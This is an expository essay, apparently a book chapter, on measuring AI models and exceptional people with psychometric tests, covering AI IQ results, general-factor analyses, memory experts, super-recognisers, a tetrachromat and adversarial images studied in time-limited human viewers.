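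Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe the models' grasp of visual scenes as largely stagnant and suspect an architectural limit that more data and computing power may not remove. Their newest results don't fit this view well. Most of the gain on missing parts came after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the figures show no sign that it has stopped. However, the AIQ can't show whether models have improved on Visual Puzzles, in which people choose the pieces that make up a shape, because it has no counterpart to that test. No model had scored above 2 on it in 2024, one of the worst results that year.

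Without human results on the new questions, it is impossible to tell whether 80% on the pictures is better or worse than an ordinary adult would do. A scale built on other models also has an unusual unit, the odds of a correct answer relative to a reference model. The researchers estimate that Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly are about 52 times those of the reference model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so on a typical question this means a rise from about 64% correct to about 99%. The figure would change if a different model were the reference.

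Gemini 3.0 Flash soon reached the higher ceiling on the four series subtests by answering every question correctly, and the researchers expect the benchmark to miss changes in future models unless they keep adding harder items. The scale never worked for vocabulary. The researchers made those questions harder by using rarer words, as test makers do for people, but the models did about as well on rare words as on common ones. If the order of difficulty differs between models and people, measurement invariance is in doubt, since a question that separates stronger people from weaker ones may not distinguish between models.

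### Recognising an answer and remembering one

The switch to multiple choice may have changed what the subtests measure. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored at the 9th percentile on the WAIS-IV vocabulary test, which required it to write definitions. It got 96% right on the AIQ vocabulary test, where it chose each definition from five options, even though most of the words were rare. The two tests use different words and marking, but a gap this large suggests that recognising a definition and producing one are different skills for the model.

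Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, isolated the effect of format by giving models the same pattern puzzles with and without answer options. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% when it chose from eight options and 38.5% when it had to write the answer itself, while GPT-5 scored 54% with options and 60.5% without. The format therefore determines which of the two models looks better at abstract reasoning.

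The working-memory subtests do not test a model's memory the way they test a person's. When a psychologist reads out nine digits, the person has to keep them in mind to repeat them. A model receives the digits in its prompt, where they remain while it writes its reply. A person could also repeat the digits perfectly by reading them off a card, but that would not test memory. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that access to the full text gave the models an advantage on some subtests.

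The AIQ takes this further, because its longest question shows 1,600 digits and asks which of four series printed below is the same. That is proofreading. It is difficult, and the older models often failed at it, so the subtest does measure something about how accurately a model handles long inputs. But a patient person with a ruler could also do it, and the fact that nobody can remember 1,600 digits after one hearing has no bearing on the comparison. (Trained memory experts do exceed the nine digits of the WAIS-IV, and by a long way.)

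Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, suggest that the length of a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, might serve as a rough proxy for short-term memory. The comparison works for capacity but not for working memory, which psychologists define as both holding information against interference and doing something with it. A model doesn't need to hold information that stays in its prompt.

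Haznitrama and her colleagues tested the remaining part. In their version of a standard game, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. Once the player finds it, it moves to a box that has not held it before, so a good player avoids boxes that can't contain it. Scores range from 0 to 1. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but when the boxes appeared only as an image, several scored close to zero on the harder version. In one comparison, adding a text description raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

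Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to use information they already have. The evidence for the claim about people is good, although the group was small. The claim about models is less certain, because the added text only gave them the same information in a form that was easier to read. A model that misreads a grid will choose badly even if it reasons well, and the weaker models often picked boxes that didn't exist. The stronger models more often reopened boxes they should have ruled out, which fits the researchers' explanation better. On text versions, the best models matched or beat people.

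### How researchers extract a general factor

A full-scale IQ makes sense for people because those who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at visual puzzles and mental arithmetic. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests are almost always positively correlated, and proposed that one general factor, which he called g, explains the correlations. Whether a single score means anything for an AI model depends partly on whether models have such a factor.

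Suppose a group of subjects takes K tests. The researcher rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. A standard procedure, principal component analysis, then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from subject to subject. The variance of this sum is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, written λ₁. Since K rescaled tests have a total variance of K, the component accounts for a share of

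λ₁ / K

If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, then λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r. Ten tests that correlate at 0.45, a typical figure for people, give λ₁ = 5.05 and a share of 5.05/10, or 50.5%. Ten unrelated tests would give a share of 10%.

Factor analysis is a similar method that excludes the variance a test shares with no other test, such as the effect of an awkward answer format. In the example, it would give 45% instead of the 50.5% from principal components. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, depending on the method and the tests.

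The figures for models are higher. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, which left 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that these tests correlated at 0.73 on average and that the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% in 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% in 19 models on five benchmarks, but it used principal components, which push the figure up, especially when there are few tests.

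A general factor describes how subjects differ from one another, not how able they are, so it does not show that models have more general intelligence than people. The correlations between tests would stay the same if every model lost 20 points on every test, or on the same one test. The factor is therefore compatible with the models' uneven profiles on the WAIS-IV.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the pattern of positive correlations breaks down once perceptual reasoning is included. Their evidence was that the models scored far lower on perceptual reasoning, but they seem to have overlooked that scores can differ in level and still be correlated. Across the six models that took all three indexes, perceptual reasoning correlates at about 0.5 with verbal comprehension, much as in people. Its correlation with working memory is close to zero, but half of the six models had the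 maximum working memory score, which could hide a correlation. Six models are too few to settle whether the pattern holds.

### Ability, size or similar tests

One explanation for the strong factor is that models have a shared ability that helps them with everything. Ilić and Gignac cautiously suggest that this ability is a general efficiency in processing information and solving problems. They don't call it intelligence, because high scores might reflect achievement (what a model has learned) more than an ability to deal with new problems. Psychologists also disagree about what g is in people. Some regard it as a real capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think it is only a summary, and that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small processes, or because abilities help one another grow during childhood.

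Kearns thinks the factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a sample that mixes small and large ones will show strong correlations between any two tests. The same would happen if we tested people aged 4 to 40. The older ones would do better at both vocabulary and arithmetic, and the general factor would look very large. Kearns proposes a statistical model that includes size as a cause of the abilities, and reports that it fits benchmark results better and removes the dominant factor.

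The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model's network, explained only 25% of the differences between models in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. But parameters are a crude measure of size and take no account of how much text a model learned from or how good the text was. Explaining the factor by size also doesn't rule out general ability, because a larger network could give a model that ability, just as age gives it to children.

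The benchmarks may also be too similar. All 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study were in text, and several came from the same collection of exam questions. Haznitrama and colleagues take their 75% as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Their own visual pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks, though across a small number of models. Psychologists have answered this objection for human tests by comparing test batteries that different people built for different purposes. The general factors from these batteries correlate above 0.95.

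The sample of models also matters, as it did for the personality inventories. Kearns points out that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests. He also describes an earlier study in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain the scores of 29 models. The largest factor accounted for 33% of the shared variance and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

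### The general factor over time

David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, examined whether the general factor changes as models improve. Newer models beat older ones on almost every benchmark, which inflates the correlations just as age would in a mixed group of children and adults. To remove this effect, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, then correlated how far models scored above or below that line. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains part of the factor, but most of it remains among models of similar age.

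He also grouped the models by release date. On the five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, the share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 77% for those from April to September 2024. For later models he had results on only four benchmarks. On those four, the share was 64%, compared with 92% and 80% in the two earlier periods. Krakauer reads this as a real split, in which every company at first scaled up much the same design and later specialised, for instance in models that reason at length before answering.

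The samples are very small for such a conclusion. The figures of 92% and 77% come from seven models each, and the 64% comes from four. Krakauer treats the last period as descriptive, and his significance tests did not confirm a second factor in any period where he could run them. Models were also nearing the maximum score on the older benchmarks. Once most models score above 90% on school arithmetic, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with other results, and this ceiling effect alone can shrink a general factor. A weaker factor among the top models would also match a pattern found in people, since Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported in 1989 that correlations between mental tests are highest among people with low IQs.

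Krakauer goes further and argues that there is now a trade-off between abilities. He subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks had almost equal weight in the factor, so after it is subtracted, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above its own general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks of equal weight and equal leftover variance, the average correlation would be exactly −1/4, with or without a trade-off.

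## People whom standard tests fail to measure

The digit series on the Wechsler scale stop at nine because hardly anyone can repeat more after one hearing. A person's digit span is the longest series they can repeat, and psychologists use it as a measure of short-term memory, the small store that keeps a phone number in mind while someone dials it. Most adults manage about seven digits. In the late 1970s a student at Carnegie Mellon University trained until he could repeat 79.

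### A memory span of 79 digits

The student, Steve Faloon, is called S.F. in the psychological literature. Anders Ericsson, who ran the experiment with William Chase, recalled in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped for. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second. After he recalled a series correctly, the next was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported that his span rose from 7 digits to 38 in about six months, and to 70 a year later. He reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which Ericsson and Chase wrote with Faloon.

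Faloon, a keen runner, turned the digits into race times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile, so he had one familiar fact to remember instead of four digits. Later he sorted the times into groups, and the groups into larger groups. When the researchers gave him digits that made no plausible running time, his span fell almost to where it had started. When they gave him letters, he could repeat only about six.

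The result with letters matters most because it shows that Faloon's short-term store had not grown. A larger store would have held more letters as well as more digits. Chase and Ericsson theorized from his case that skilled people store what they hear in long-term memory, linked to the current situation, and can retrieve it almost at once. On this theory, an untrained person's digit span depends mainly on short-term capacity, while Faloon's came to depend on what he knew about running. The test therefore measured different things in him at the start and end of his training, although the instructions and marking stayed the same. Anyone who used his digit span of 79 to estimate his letter span would overestimate it by a factor of 13.

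Using longer series would not fix the problem, since Ericsson and his co-authors saw no limit to what practice with a good technique could achieve. An examiner who wants to measure someone's short-term capacity has to suspect that the person is using a code, then switch to material the code doesn't cover. Chase and Ericsson noted that expert mental calculators generally have spans two or three times the normal length, a side effect of holding intermediate results in their heads.

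A digit-span test can also underestimate a person's memory. Chao Lu set a Guinness record by memorising 67,890 decimals of pi, but Hu, Ericsson and colleagues found that his digit span was ordinary (*Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*). Lu's skill worked when he could study digits at his own pace, which a digit-span test does not allow. A psychologist judging by span alone would think Faloon had an astonishing memory and Lu an average one.

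Later memory athletes show how narrow such skills can be. Ramon, Miellet and colleagues (2016), in *Super-Memorizers Are Not Super-Recognizers*, tested two champions who had held world records for learning names and faces. One had learned 215 German names and the matching faces in 15 minutes. In the laboratory, both were far better than students at linking names to faces, but like the students, they had trouble with upside-down faces and faces from another ethnic group. They had trained themselves to link names to faces, but this training does not seem to have changed how they perceive faces.

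### Super-recognisers and the end of the scale

Some people have an extraordinary ability to recognise faces, usually without any training. The standard test of face recognition is the Cambridge Face Memory Test, which psychologists use mainly to diagnose developmental prosopagnosia, a severe, lifelong difficulty recognising faces. The test taker studies six faces and then picks them out from sets of three in 72 questions. These questions separate poor recognisers from average ones, but the best recognisers get nearly all of them right.

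Russell, Duchaine and Nakayama (2009), in *Super-recognizers*, therefore used a longer version with 30 harder questions. The extra pictures show the faces with hair and with changing expressions, and the same wrong faces keep coming back, so a vague sense of having seen a face before doesn't help. The researchers gave this test to three women and one man who said they were unusually good with faces, and to 25 other people for comparison. Both groups also tried to identify celebrities from photographs taken before they became famous. All four scored higher on both tests than anyone in the comparison group.

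A further experiment suggests that these four used the ordinary human process, only more effectively. Nearly everyone is worse at recognising faces upside down. Turning the faces over impaired the super-recognisers' performance more than the comparison group's, and the comparison group's more than that of people with prosopagnosia. If super-recognisers relied on a trick like Faloon's, the impairment should not grow steadily with ability. Four volunteers are a small sample, but if this is right, the standard test measured the right ability in super-recognisers and only lacked questions hard enough for them.

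Super-recognisers were soon scoring near the maximum again. The Association for Psychological Science reports that four police super-recognisers averaged nearly 96% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, while police trainees averaged 81%. Dunn, Summersby and colleagues (2020) wrote in *UNSW Face Test* that super-recognisers typically score at or near the maximum on existing tests, so they built a deliberately hard one. In its first part, people memorise 20 studio portraits and then pick out the same faces among 40 snapshots. In the second, they sort snapshots by whether each shows a person whose portrait they have just seen.

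Guessing gives an average score of 50% on this test. A sample of 290 ordinary people averaged 58.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and nobody scored above 75%. More than 20,000 people took the test online, many of them drawn by articles about super-recognisers, and the best score among them was 93.3%.

The test is hard enough to distinguish among the best performers, but this makes it almost useless for measuring people who are worse than average. With 120 questions and two possible answers to each, someone who guesses throughout will score between about 41% and 59% nineteen times in twenty, so an average person's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Dunn and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted a screening tool for the top of the range, and a standard test already covered the bottom.

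Researchers usually define a super-recogniser as someone who scores at least two standard deviations above the average on a face-recognition test. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of people score that high, so the common claim that 2–3% of people are super-recognisers follows largely from the definition. Ability with faces varies continuously, and nobody has found a gap that separates super-recognisers from everyone else.

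*Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures* compared 32 super-recognisers with 32 matched controls and found that, as a group, they were better at perceiving, matching and remembering faces. Individuals vary more than the group result suggests. In one study described in *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, four of seven super-recognisers beat the controls at matching, and only one of those four was also better at a memory task. A single score near the top of the scale may therefore not show an employer whether someone is good at comparing a face with a photograph, as a passport officer must, or at remembering faces, as an officer watching security footage must.

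Two people could get the same high score on a face recognition test without a time limit by using quite different methods. Forensic examiners compare faces feature by feature and can become very accurate, but they need time. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that super-recognisers already did well after two seconds.

Super-recognisers' advantage may come partly from where they look. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (Dunn, Varela and colleagues, 2025) used eye-movement records from 37 super-recognisers and 68 typical viewers who had studied each face for five seconds. The researchers reconstructed what had reached each person's retina and fed the images to nine face-matching programs. The programs matched faces more accurately from what super-recognisers had looked at, even after the researchers allowed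 for the larger area they took in. But the difference was small, and in the main comparison it only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, so where people look can hardly be the whole explanation.

### A colour test for a fourth cone

Test makers could write harder face recognition questions of the same kind, but making colour vision tests harder in this way would not work for a woman who may see an extra dimension of colour.

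The human eye normally has three types of cone, the cells that make colour vision possible. They respond most strongly to short, middle and long wavelengths. Two physically different lights look identical if they produce the same three responses, so an observer can match any colour by adjusting three lights until all three responses are equal to those the colour produces. A tetrachromat, someone with four types of cone and a brain that uses all four signals, would have a fourth response to match and would usually still see a difference with only three lights.

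Standard colour tests are designed to detect a missing or weakened dimension of colour vision. The best known, the Ishihara plates, show numbers made of coloured dots that people with a red-green deficiency cannot read. A tetrachromat passes, just as a person with ordinary colour vision does. An ordinary screen cannot reveal tetrachromacy either, because it mixes every colour from three lights (Jordan and Mollon, 2019, *Tetrachromacy*).

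The women most likely to be tetrachromats are the mothers and daughters of men with anomalous trichromacy, a mild colour deficiency that affects about 6% of men. These men have three types of cone, but one type contains a pigment with shifted sensitivity instead of the normal middle-wave or long-wave pigment. The genes for these pigments are on the X chromosome. A woman can have the normal genes on one X chromosome and a shifted one on the other. Each cone cell uses only one of her X chromosomes, so her retina contains four types of cone. About 12% of women have this combination of genes.

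For *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy* (2010), Jordan, Deeb and colleagues recruited 24 carriers of deuteranomaly, the more common form of anomalous trichromacy, in which the middle-wave pigment is shifted, and 7 carriers of the rarer form. Their main test used a part of the spectrum where short-wave cones hardly respond. People with normal vision have only two cone responses to equalise there, so two adjustments should be enough for a perfect match.

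On each trial, the participant saw three brief flashes, two of pure orange and one of red mixed with green, and had to pick the odd one out. A computer varied the proportion of red to green and the brightness of the orange across 90 combinations, and ran the full set three times. A person with normal vision should be slow and inaccurate around the combination where the mixture and the orange look the same, while a tetrachromat should have no such difficulty at any combination.

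Eighteen of the 24 carriers took this test, along with the 7 others and 22 controls. One woman, whom the researchers call cDa29, made no errors and was about equally quick at every combination. She did the same two months later. Every other group did worse at certain combinations, as expected.

In a second test, nine carriers rated how different 15 painted discs looked from one another. The researchers had mixed the paints so that two sets of discs would look alike to people with normal vision but different to men with deuteranomaly. None of the 16 controls separated the two sets. Four carriers did, including cDa29, but the other three had made errors in the test with lights. The study is usually cited as finding one tetrachromat in 24, but only 18 carriers took the test with lights. The results of the three who separated the discs but made errors with the lights could mean that the extra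 signal is stronger in some carriers than in others.

cDa29 also read the Ishihara plates without a mistake, which told the researchers only that she wasn't colour-blind. Finer steps of the same sort might not have revealed more. The model in *Derivation of human chromatic discrimination ability from an information-theoretical notion of distance* (2016) predicts that a woman with her cones would be no better than others at telling neighbouring pure wavelengths apart, because her extra pigment overlaps so heavily with the normal ones. Her advantage would lie in mixtures. An examiner who made a wavelength test harder and harder would probably conclude that her vision was normal.

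A genetic test cannot replace testing with lights either. Another carrier, cDa15, had pigments almost as well separated as cDa29's (an estimated 11 nanometres against 12) but showed nothing unusual on either test. *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision in the Human Brain* (2024) reports simulations in which a human fourth cone produced four-dimensional colour vision only when the simulated surroundings contained an idealised, maximal range of colour contrasts. A pigeon's fourth cone, which is more distinct from the other three, produced it in all the surroundings the researchers tried.

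Nobody knows how many women are like cDa29. Jordan and Mollon estimate that Britain has 3.9 million carriers, of whom 48,585 should have the best separation between pigments, but there is no suitable screening test. Recruiting women through their sons probably also misses good candidates, because a son with a very mild deficiency may never notice it, and his mother is the most likely to have well-separated pigments.

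The sons' results raise a different doubt about using most people's vision as the reference. *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers* (Bosten, Robinson and colleagues, 2005) had already shown that men with deuteranomaly can tell apart some colours that look the same to everyone else. In the 2010 study, 6 of 10 sons with deuteranomaly separated the painted discs. Clinics describe these men as deficient because the usual test plates suit the pigments most people have, but a test made for the men's own pigments would classify most people as deficient.

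### Raven's matrices and the Wechsler scale in autism

Two respected intelligence tests give different results for autistic children. For *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence* (2007), Michelle Dawson, Isabelle Soulières and colleagues gave 38 autistic children both the Wechsler scale for children and Raven's Progressive Matrices. In Raven's test, the child chooses the missing piece for each of 60 visual patterns. This requires very little language, while much of the Wechsler scale requires spoken answers, some of them about social conventions.

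The autistic children averaged around the 26th percentile on the Wechsler scale and the 56th on Raven's. A comparison group of 24 non-autistic children did about equally well on both tests. A third of the autistic children scored in the range of intellectual disability on the Wechsler scale, but only 5% did on Raven's.

The gap looks bigger in percentiles than in IQ points because most people score near the middle, where a few IQ points move a child past many others. The difference between the 26th percentile and the 56th is about 12 IQ points, which is still enough to change how a school treats a child. Outdated norms for Raven's test are unlikely to explain the gap, since they would have raised the other children's scores as well.

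Sven Bölte and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2009 with 48 autistic people, 28 people with other diagnoses and 25 without any. Only the autistic group did better on Raven's than on the Wechsler scale, but the gap was much smaller than in 2007 and appeared only in those with a Wechsler IQ below 85. Regression to the mean probably explains some of that gap, because people selected for a low score on one test tend to do better on the next. Bölte and colleagues recommended the Wechsler scale as the first choice for more able autistic people, and Raven's as an addition for those with low scores. In 2016 Nader and colleagues, a team that included Dawson and Soulières, used the newer fourth edition of the Wechsler children's scale and again found the gap in 25 autistic children but not in typical children. The effect therefore seems real, but its size depends a good deal on which autistic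 people take part.

Dawson and colleagues concluded that the Wechsler scale underestimates autistic intelligence, but Raven's may overestimate it. Autistic people often do especially well on the Wechsler subtest that involves rebuilding designs with blocks, so finding visual patterns may be a particular strength that doesn't extend to other kinds of reasoning. For most people, the two tests agree well enough that psychologists don't have to choose between them. When the scores disagree, psychologists need outside evidence, such as how quickly the children learn new material, to judge which is more accurate. Until they have it, reporting a child's separate abilities is safer than reporting either total score.

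### Giving a harder test to younger people

Gifted schoolchildren present a simpler problem, since they mainly need a test that goes beyond their school's curriculum. Above-level testing gives them tests meant for older people. According to Nature (2016), the method began when Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, gave a battery of tests to a young prodigy called Joseph Bates. It included the SAT, the American college-admissions exam that 16- to 18-year-olds normally take. Bates scored well above the university's admission threshold and enrolled there at 13.

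Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 and used the SAT to find others. The exam works for 12- and 13-year-olds in the top 3% of their year because it is neither too easy nor too hard for them, and their scores spread out much as those of ordinary high-school students do. By 1992 more than a million American children of about this age had taken it, mostly through talent searches. A group that large would include at least a hundred children with an ability found in one child in 10,000, whereas the norming sample of an IQ test would probably include none.

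Studies that followed the children into adulthood provide evidence that these scores are meaningful. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) covers five groups totaling more than 5,000 participants. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) traced 320 people who had scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal before they turned 13, which put them in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age. Ten years later, they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the rate in the general population. Those with stronger mathematical than verbal ability at 12 tended to choose different careers from those with the opposite pattern.

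That result could mean only that very able children do well. To show that the harder test adds information, researchers need to compare children who would all have reached the top of an easier one. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided over 2,300 people from the top 1% into quarters by their SAT scores at 13 and followed them for more than 25 years. All four quarters might well have had the same score on a school test, but people in the higher quarters earned more doctorates and patents and published more scientific papers.

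A separate talent search at Duke University found 259 children with scores in the same 1-in-10,000 range. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents. Matthew Makel, who led the study, told Duke Today (2016) that an easier test, or even the same test a year or two later, would not have distinguished these children from many of their peers.

The follow-ups do not prove that the ability measured at 12 caused everything that came later. A high score also brought opportunities, as it did for Bates, and the children whose parents entered them in talent searches probably had other advantages. The exam may also measure something slightly different at this age. Most 12-year-olds have not been formally taught algebra, so they have to work out answers that a 17-year-old may remember from class. This suited Stanley's purpose, but it means a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old with the same score do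 not necessarily have the same ability.

### What better tests can repair

In most of these cases the problem was the particular test, because a better one was possible. But above-level testing needs an older group whose exam is hard enough, and adults at the top of their field have no such group. Testing these adults requires writing new questions, as Dunn and colleagues did for faces, or finding a new kind of task, as Jordan and colleagues did for colour.

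Researchers also need a reason to look for an ability before they design a task to measure it. Jordan and colleagues knew from genetics which women to test and which wavelengths to use, and the first super-recognisers came forward themselves. Someone with an ability that nobody expects will get an ordinary result on a standard test, as cDa29 did with the Ishihara plates, and the examiner will have no reason to investigate. Better theory reduces the risk of missing such an ability, but test makers cannot be sure they have removed it.

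The only limit that better questions can't remove is that a percentile requires other people to compare with, and a sufficiently unusual person has none. This is true even when psychologists can measure quite precisely what the person can do. Researchers can establish that cDa29, a tetrachromat, distinguishes a red-green mixture from orange at every combination they tried, but they can't say whether she is good or bad at this for a tetrachromat until they find more tetrachromats.

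## Vision tests for systems that do not see as people do

The tetrachromat cDa29 has only one more type of cone than most people, yet standard colour tests did not detect what she could do. AI models differ from people far more in how they take in a picture. When researchers compare a model's answers with a person's about the same photograph, the two may not have received the same information.

People see sharply only with the fovea, the centre of the retina, which covers about five degrees of the visual field. Further out, vision is blurry and nearly colour-blind. People make up for this by moving their eyes, so what they see in a picture depends on where they look and how long they have. The classifiers in the ImageNet competition received the whole picture at once, as a grid of pixels that was equally sharp everywhere. Most current models that handle both images and text divide a picture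 into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. If software shrinks a large photograph to fit the model's input limit, fine details disappear and the model cannot recover them. Many models also receive a video as a limited number of still frames.

The difference is greater for text. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, points out that people perceive text only by sight or, with braille, by touch. A language model uses neither. Software divides the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. "Raspberry" might reach the model as two or three numbers, none of which shows the letters. A person can count the r's by looking at the word, but the model must have learned how each token is spelled. The paper says this process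 loses information, as other forms of perception do, and cites models' difficulties with spelling as a sign of the loss.

They also call text perception an easier version of reading, because the model doesn't have to find letters and words in a picture first. The same difference in input therefore helps models with comprehension but hinders them in spelling. Under the framework, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. This standard is reasonable for comprehension, since the meaning is the same either way, but less useful for spelling, because the person can see the answer and the model can't.

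### Firestone's argument for fair comparisons

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that researchers must allow for such differences before they can conclude from a machine's failure that it lacks an ability. He based this on the distinction between performance and competence, and took his examples from research on infants and animals.

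Babies drop their favourite toys, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity, so psychologists tested them in a way that required only looking. They staged puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

A test that allows for a subject's limitation can also confirm a real difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

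Firestone recommended three ways to make comparisons between people and machines "species-fair". Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on people, or adapt the task to each. For example, a classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so a researcher could give people the same list instead of letting them answer freely.

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. This prevents many accidental advantages, but it doesn't guarantee equal access to a picture. In one second, a person can see only a few parts of a photograph sharply, while a classifier gets every pixel however long the photograph is displayed.

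Firestone's argument is useful only when someone removes the obstacle and repeats the test, because otherwise a defender of machines could excuse any failure by naming another obstacle. The argument also concerns similarity between minds, which isn't always what people want to know. For example, a factory that uses cameras to find cracks in metal has no reason to blur the corners of the image to make the comparison with human inspectors fair.

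### Images that fool classifiers and hurried people

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model go wrong. In a well-known case, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made a classifier label it a gibbon, although people could see no change. Many researchers took such errors as evidence that classifiers process images in a completely different way from people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people make similar errors when they get only a glimpse. They used photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. To build the altered images, they combined ten neural networks and gave them an extra first layer that blurred each picture away from its centre, as the eye does. For each photograph X, they searched for the altered version X′ that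 minimises

−log P(target | X′), with max |X′ − X| = 32

P is the probability that a network assigns to the wrong class, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat. Minimizing −log P maximizes this probability. The second part prevents any pixel value from changing by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. A change of that size is visible, but people with enough time still see a cat.

The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten noise patterns that interfered with further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog". This setup did two things that Firestone recommended two years later. The blur gave the networks a human limit, and the short exposure restricted people to something closer to a machine's single pass through the image.

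The added pattern could have caused more mistakes just by making the images harder to see, so the researchers also showed images with the pattern upside down, which kept its colours and contrast. In two networks not used to build the images, the upside-down pattern changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the upright pattern succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright pattern than with the upside-down one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

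In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane, altered to look like a dog to a network, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of images, people chose the intended class more than half the time. The pattern therefore pushed people towards the same wrong answer as the networks, which poor visibility alone wouldn't do.

The experiment shows that some of the features that networks rely on also influence human vision in the first moments. An error on an altered image therefore does not prove that a classifier works entirely differently from human vision. But with pets, only 22 of the 35 participants showed the effect, doing worse with the upright pattern than with the upside-down one. Without a time limit, people generally saw the right animal or vegetable.

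Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why time makes a difference. The brain has many feedback connections, which the networks lacked, and these may make people more robust when they have time to use them. Or people may have weaknesses of their own that images built with such networks don't exploit. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary for a visual task that others had thought required it, which is a reason for caution about the first explanation.

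*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later study by an overlapping team, supports the main result, reporting that subtle alterations also affect people's judgements. Evidence is more divided on whether people can tell how a machine will label an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports reliable agreement between people and machines on images ranging from television static to photographs of objects.

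*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. Some of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and the few available answers. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. This criticism applies less to the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, because an upside-down pattern has the same colours as the upright one. But the paper shows that researchers can make people and machines appear similar or different by changing the answer options.

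### X-rays with a signal that radiologists can't see

Testing people and AI systems under equal conditions assumes that both can detect the relevant signal. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that AI models could infer a patient's recorded race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. Extra viewing time would help radiologists only if they could see the signal.

A human baseline is of little use here. If radiologists can only guess, any model that does better than guessing is "superhuman", whether it is right 70% or 99% of the time. The human result also can't show how much information the images contain or whether a model has used all of it. Researchers can still measure accuracy, because the correct answers come from patient records and not from people looking at the images. To find out what the signal is, they can blur or crop the images, or compare patients with similar bodies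 and diseases, and see when a model's accuracy falls. (Race in a medical record is a social category, so a high score shows only that something in the images is correlated with it.)

Jordan and colleagues could likewise mark cDa29's answers without seeing the difference themselves, because they knew which lights they had shown her. In medicine, signals that people can't see also affect safety. A doctor checking a diagnostic model's work can't see whether it used information about race, so a hospital would have to compare the model's error rates between groups of patients.

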